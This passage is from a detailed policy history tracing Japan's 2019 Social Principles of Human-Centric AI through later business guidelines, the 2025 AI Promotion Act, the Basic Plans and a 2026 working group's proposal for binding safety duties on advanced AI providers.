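There is clearer evidence that the OECD influenced Japan. Sudo came back from AIGO's second meeting wanting the Japanese draft to include more about governance and more encouragement for industry, because, Sudo said, the OECD was actively writing about both. Hori explained that Ema had cut the governance passage heavily, and offered to send the longer version. The final governance passage covers identifying problems and assessing impacts as well as making rules.

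At the same December meeting, an official from METI asked for the text to include the word "trust". The official said that people around the world were debating trust in new technology, and that one reason for companies to explain their systems was to win that trust. Sudo agreed that the idea was important in international meetings. Kitano added that trusted AI was the main theme of a Partnership on AI working group he chaired. The final text calls for "trust in the technology" and for a mechanism to ensure trust in AI and in the data and algorithms behind it.

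Hori also reported a disagreement in Montreal about accountability. Participants from American industry did not want to answer for how a system reached its results, while Europeans thought the process could not be ignored. Ohya's proposal that companies explain their checks is closer to the American position, but Ohya made it before Hori described the debate, so the idea did not come from Montreal.

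The coming G20 meetings also affected the wording. After the public comments, the secretariat replaced a reference to international cooperation with a vaguer one to "international mechanisms". Urakawa noticed the change in February, and Kitano suggested restoring the original because the government might want to call for such cooperation at the G20. The final text refers to "an international system of cooperation".

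### The comparison with the European draft

The European Commission's expert group published draft ethics guidelines in December 2018, on almost the same timetable as Japan. The secretariat compared the two drafts for the February meeting and found that they largely agreed. The European draft was less specific about education and had no counterpart to Japan's principles of fair competition and innovation. The secretariat thought Japan could promote these two as its own.

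This claim is stronger for fair competition than for innovation. The European draft was a set of ethics guidelines, so one would hardly expect it to cover industrial policy, and the OECD dealt with innovation at length.

The European draft, unlike Japan's, also explained how to build ethical and legal requirements into a system's design, gave examples of redress such as compensation and apologies, and included a checklist for putting the principles into practice. The secretariat gave members a provisional translation of the checklist, but the final Japanese text has nothing similar. A proposal to add "security by design" also failed after Nakagawa objected that the term was too narrow.

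Nakagawa thought the disagreement over human intervention reflected a deeper difference. In his view, Europeans still believed that people could fully control AI as a tool, whereas the Japanese approach was to work with AI, which was becoming more like an environment. His account is hard to reconcile with the Social Principles, which describe AI as a tool.

### Takeda's speech in Marrakesh

Members also presented their ideas to UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. In December 2018, Takeda spoke at its Marrakesh forum on AI in Africa, on a panel with speakers from the European Union, China and African countries. UNESCO used the term "human-centred", but Takeda proposed "human-oriented". He said that some people blamed the idea of putting humans at the centre for the damage humans had done to the environment. Takeda wanted an AI society for all human beings,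 "especially for the future ones".

In February, Takeda told the Council that he had wanted an eye-catching message. The argument came from an internationally bestselling philosophy book, and he had checked it with philosophy professors.

Takeda also reduced the seven principles to three: equal access to AI education so that nobody is left behind, fair competition under international rules, and a society in which everyone can be creative and live peacefully with AI. He left out privacy, security and accountability, which many principles from other countries already covered, and kept the two subjects on which Japan had the most to add.

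According to Takeda, the ambassadors at the forum liked the speech and UNESCO asked to put it on its website. When he reported back, the other members did not discuss the new term. A month later, ministers adopted the Social Principles with "human-centric" in the title, and the OECD and the G20 both used "human-centred" in their own principles.

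## What became of the principles in Japan's later AI rules?

The Social Principles are still government policy, and their wording has not changed. The AI plan that the Cabinet approved in July 2026 cites the version of 29 March 2019. For companies, however, later guidelines have largely replaced the principles, and Japan has also had an AI law since 2025.

### The Council after 2019

The Council kept meeting after 2019, mostly to hear and comment on reports from ministries. The published meeting summaries give members' opinions without names and record no decision to change the text of the principles.

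According to the Cabinet Office's summary of the 24 December 2020 meeting, a member thought the principles might need minor changes as people's contact with AI developed. The summary also mentions a suggestion that the secretariat chart how far the principles had contributed to each ministry's work. Neither idea appears in the summaries from September 2021 or December 2022.

The September 2021 meeting was largely about UNESCO's draft recommendation on AI ethics (Cabinet Office, *令和 3 年度 第 2 回 人間中心の AI 社会原則会議 議事要旨*, 2021). The draft opposed giving AI legal personality. Japan had asked for that passage to be deleted, but most countries that spoke were against this. Members of the Council thought the diplomats had misunderstood the issue. The diplomats, many of whom specialised in human rights, seemed to think the question was whether a robot deserved the same recognition as a human being. The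 members had in mind the kind of legal personality a company has, which could give a self-driving car its own pool of money to compensate accident victims automatically.

At the same meeting, a member hoped more people from industry would join such panels so that the principles would become properly known. This suggests that the principles were not well known two and a half years after ministers adopted them.

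In December 2022, Sudo told members that their discussions would feed into a policy paper on Japan's basic position on AI. ChatGPT had come out a month earlier. Members said that anyone could now direct a large language model in ordinary language, without expensive training, and that governance had to take this into account. One wanted to revisit the questions debated at the start of the deep-learning boom, according to the Cabinet Office's summary.

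In May 2023 the government referred the issue of generative AI to a new and much smaller body, the AI Strategy Council, which had eight members under Matsuo. The government did not revise the Social Principles, although this would have been a good time to do so. Within about two weeks the council produced a paper on the main issues, and that paper led to the guidelines companies use today.

It is unclear whether the older Council still exists. A Cabinet Office list of 1 April 2023 names 24 members, with Sudo and Kitano still in charge. The slides for Sudo's March 2025 talk, 須藤 (2025), *先進的生成AIシステムとAI人材育成*, give his title as chair of the Council, although other bodies were doing the work by then.

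### The ministries' first guidelines

MIC published guidelines on the use of AI in August 2019, five months after ministers adopted the Social Principles. The Council probably had little influence on them, because MIC had already published draft principles for them in July 2018, two months after the Review Council was set up. The introduction to MIC's *報告書2022* (2022) describes the guidelines as the work of the ministry's own council and does not mention the Social Principles.

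The same report quotes the June 2022 plan for a digital society, in which the Cabinet instructed ministries to follow the seven principles when promoting the use of AI, including in government offices. In its action plan on business and human rights, which Global NAPs' *Japan* reproduces, the Japanese government likewise asks all ministries to keep promoting the Social Principles, but neither passage sets a target that anyone could check.

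METI's AI governance guidelines, published on 9 July 2021 and updated in January 2022, are much more closely connected to the Social Principles. At a Hitachi forum in October 2021, Takuya Izumi, the METI official who led the drafting, described the Social Principles and the OECD's principles as the "what", meaning the values that society should aim for, and the guidelines as part of the "how". Hitachi's journal, 日立評論, published the talk as *社会から信頼されるAIを実現するためのAIガバナンス*.

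The guidelines contain 14 goals for action, arranged as a cycle:

1. The company studies what good and harm its AI could do, how the public sees the technology, and how experienced its own staff are.
2. It sets its own goals.
3. It builds a management system, which must include a check on how far each AI system falls short of the goals. People who do not work directly on the system should take part in the check.
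4. It monitors the systems in use and considers publishing the results.
5. It reviews whether the management system works, if possible with outside advice, and starts again when circumstances change.

A lender, for example, might aim to treat applicants of different ages fairly. Staff from another department would compare the system's decisions with that goal, and the developers would then correct the system. Izumi did not think falling short of a goal was reason enough to stop developing or selling a system. A company can skip some steps, such as setting goals or asking outsiders, if it has reasons to.

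The Social Principles had no such procedure. But because each company chooses its own goals, two companies could follow the guidelines equally well and still have very different standards.

### The AI Guidelines for Business

On 19 April 2024, the two ministries replaced MIC's guidelines of 2017 and 2019 and METI's governance guidelines with a single document, the *AI Guidelines for Business*. It is not binding either. MIC's *安全・安心なAI利活用環境整備について* (2024), a set of slides by a ministry official, describes the Social Principles as the foundation of the Guidelines. The Guidelines keep the Council's three values as ideals that Japan should continue to pursue.

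The ministries then compared the Social Principles with nine other documents, including the OECD's principles and American and European texts, and drew up ten guiding principles from the common elements. They also added a section for the most advanced systems, which comes from the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7 talks on generative AI that began under Japan's chairmanship in 2023.

The table compares the 2019 principles with the ten guiding principles as MIC summarised them.

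| Social Principles (2019) | Guidelines for Business (2024) | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| Human-centric | 1. Human-centric | Adds action against false and biased information made by AI |
| No separate principle | 2. Safety | New: companies analyse risks and prevent harmful uses outside a system's purpose |
| Fairness, accountability and transparency | 3. Fairness; 6. Transparency; 7. Accountability | Split into three; adds human judgement, information on a system's limits, and record-keeping |
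| Privacy | 4. Privacy protection | Refers to privacy law and companies' published policies |
| Security | 5. Security | Concentrates on protecting systems from attack |
| Education and literacy | 8. Education and literacy | Concerns staff and business partners instead of schools and policymakers |
| Fair competition | 9. Fair competition | Keeps the general aim, without the passage on dominant countries |
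| Innovation | 10. Innovation | Adds compatible systems and technical standards; omits reform of regulations |

Most of the changes arose because the Social Principles were mainly for the state, whereas the Guidelines are for organisations that develop, provide or use AI in their work. Companies are responsible for the first seven guiding principles themselves. Education, fair competition and innovation depend heavily on government, so the Guidelines only expect companies to work on them together with the rest of society. Two of these three subjects are the ones that the Council's secretariat had wanted to promote abroad as Japan's own.

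The fairness principle also includes human intervention, which the Council had decided to leave out. The Guidelines ask companies to consider using human judgement at suitable moments instead of leaving decisions to AI alone.

The ministries still consider a strict definition of AI difficult, but they describe an AI system as one that contains software able to learn and to act with some autonomy. This description excludes much of the ordinary software that the Social Principles covered.

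In early 2024, 1,049 people and organisations sent in about 4,000 comments on the draft, compared with 115 for the Social Principles in 2019. About 60% of the 2024 comments concerned copyright, and many of the people who wrote them feared that AI companies would train systems on artists' work without permission.

The ministries have also updated the Guidelines about once a year. Version 1.2, of 31 March 2026, added definitions of AI agents, which act on their own to reach a goal, and of physical AI, such as robots. The next version is due in March 2027, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI事業者ガイドライン、来年3月に更新版 AIエージェントの権限や停止の対策を体系化* (2026). Under the current proposal, developers would build a mechanism that stops an agent when it behaves abnormally, providers would monitor the whole service, and users would decide in advance what to do after an agent stops.

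Hirano chairs the MIC panel working on this update. Its 32 members include people from consumer organisations, which had no seat on the Council.

### Do companies use them?

In a survey of companies in five industry associations in October and November 2025, 81% knew of the Guidelines and 46% used them, according to 日本時事新聞. A year earlier, the figures were 79% and 40%. One of the five was the Japan Deep Learning Association, so these companies probably know more about AI rules than most. A wider survey that also covers local governments began in October 2026.

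LINE Yahoo, which runs Japan's main messaging app, consults the Guidelines when it turns general policies into internal rules. It also has an advice desk and requires all staff to take training. ASPIC, an association of cloud companies, used the Guidelines to design a certificate for services that use generative AI. Outside examiners check whether the provider discloses facts such as which model it uses and whether it trains AI on customers' data.

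Hitachi, whose chief engineer Takeda sat on the Council, has adopted AI ethics principles. It assesses projects with a checklist, takes advice from a board of outside experts and reviews the arrangement about every six months. The Social Principles asked developers and businesses to do this. But in the 2021 talks, Hitachi's managers attributed their principles to the company's analysis and its experience with infrastructure, and did not credit the Council.

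The evidence therefore shows that companies use the later Guidelines. It shows only indirectly that they use the Social Principles, because a company that follows the Guidelines adopts the Council's three values even if it has not read the original. The survey figures do not measure whether following the Guidelines made companies' products fairer or safer.

### The AI Promotion Act

The Diet passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September. The Cabinet Office says the Act was introduced because Japan was behind in developing and using AI and many people were worried about the risks. Article 3 sets out the Act's own basic ideals. The Act sets no penalties for companies, but Article 16 allows the government to investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and then give companies guidance and advice.

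The Act also requires the government to have a Basic Plan for AI, and the Cabinet adopted the first one on 23 December 2025. The AI Strategic Headquarters, which leads AI policy under the Act, had issued a guideline on the appropriate development and use of AI on 19 December.

The December 2025 guideline has partly replaced the Social Principles. In 2024, the ministries based their guidance to companies on the Social Principles. According to the Cabinet Office's text of the second Basic Plan, ministries now prepare their guidelines in line with the new guideline.

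The second plan followed only about six months later. Jiji Press' *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026) attributes the early revision to rapid progress in AI and says the draft reflected fears that models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos would help attackers break into computer systems. But Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had already asked on 19 December 2025 for a fuller plan by the summer, according to Cabinet Office slides. The Cabinet approved the second plan on 14 July 2026, according to MLex's *Japan adopts second AI Basic Plan, targets agentic AI and sovereignty* (2026).

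### Does the Basic Plan replace the Social Principles?

The second plan mentions the Social Principles twice. In the first mention, the government says it will promote innovation and deal with risks at the same time to realise the principles' ideals. In the second, near the end, it commits to considering what form the principles should take in a society built around AI. The plan therefore keeps the principles for now but allows for a revision, which would be their first.

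The plan also contains several of the Council's ideas without naming the Council. Its call for "AI sovereignty", which includes avoiding too much dependence on particular countries or companies, recalls the principles of security and fair competition. The plan also repeats the warning against over-dependence on AI, which it links to shallow thinking, and the goal of teaching everyone to use AI properly. Regulatory reform, which the Guidelines for Business left out, is a major part of the plan.

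The plan goes further on jobs than the Council did. The government will study where AI replaces workers and where it assists them, and will take measures based on the results. The plan also promotes AI in defence, a subject the Council avoided.

The plan differs from the Social Principles mainly in its purpose, which is economic growth and national strength. It lists tasks for named ministries. Matsuo and Kitano had wanted the Council to put winning in industry first, and the plan is closer to that than the Social Principles are.

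The reason for reconsidering the Social Principles is the arrival of AI agents that plan and carry out whole tasks. The Council had treated a person's choice to use AI as the human decision, which works well for a self-driving car with a known destination. This is less convincing for an agent that chooses its own steps over several days, because the person who started it may not have foreseen any of them. The plan lists three possible roles for people without recommending one: taking part in each task, supervising the process as a whole, or keeping the lead and using AI as a tool.

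The plan also aims to strengthen people's "human power", meaning abilities such as judgement, creativity and communication. The Japan Association of New Economy, a business federation, objected in its *人工知能基本計画（素案）に関する意見* (2026) that the term was vague, but the government kept it. The federation also complained that it had less than a week to comment on the draft, whereas the public had a month to comment on the Social Principles.

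### The argument over non-binding rules

Supporters of soft law mainly cite the speed of change. Izumi argued that because AI systems are complex and hard to predict, and society's goals change along with them, a law that fixes both goals and methods would soon be out of date. Izumi recommended that companies and government keep reviewing their solutions together. Council members took a similar view in December 2022, when one called the European Union's comprehensive approach premature, though instructive, and others preferred to enforce existing laws.

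Soft law was also easier to agree on internationally. A speaker at the Council's December 2020 meeting saw it as a middle way between European caution and the American preference for developing technology without asking permission. By then, more than ten European countries had asked the EU to rely mainly on soft law.

UNESCO's negotiators were less receptive. A Japanese participant told the drafting committee that its text was too regulatory, but most members wanted to give little weight to non-regulatory measures.

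One argument against relying on soft law alone is Ohya's warning at the Review Council's first meeting that an accident can bring sudden, harsh rules, as happened with drones. He thought the danger was greatest in democracies such as Japan and the United States, where the public has to accept a technology.

The Japan Association of New Economy, a business group, has a different complaint. It wants self-regulation based on guidelines, but says companies have no incentive to follow them. It proposes reducing a company's liability for damage caused by its AI if the company followed the guidelines. This would encourage companies to comply, but it would also leave some victims without full compensation and give great legal weight to guidelines that the Diet never voted on.

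Newspaper editorials on the first plan were also divided, mainly between promoting the economy and strictly managing risks, according to Masaki Maruyama's *An Analysis of Newspaper Editorials Regarding the Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan*.

The strongest evidence against a purely voluntary system is that some companies refused to cooperate when officials made inquiries under Article 16 of the Act. A Cabinet Office working group reported the refusals in November 2026, without naming the companies, and gave them as one reason for changing the law.

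The working group had presented its first proposal for binding duties on 11 November, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026). A fuller outline a week later covered providers of powerful AI that criminals could use for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological or nuclear terrorism, or that could cause serious disruption by behaving unexpectedly. These providers would have to take safety measures and report serious harm. Foreign companies would have the same duties if enough people in Japan used their services.

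The government would first ask a company for information or recommend improvements to its safety measures, and would penalize the company only if it did not comply.

日本時事新聞 reports that companies disagreed about how far the law should go. Anthropic's Japanese branch told the working group that voluntary efforts were not enough, and supported clear rules and government supervision for the developers of the most advanced models. Google warned against a rigid approach and opposed duties that apply before a product is released. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, wanted the law to cover foreign services so that domestic companies would not bear the burden alone.

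The outline is close to the limited law Ohya recommended in 2018, which would leave most development alone. The sudden, harsh rules he feared have not come so far. But the working group has not yet decided how powerful a model must be to fall under the law or how large the penalties should be, and a serious accident before it decides could still change the outcome.

Discrimination, privacy and most other subjects of the Social Principles would remain under existing laws and voluntary guidelines.
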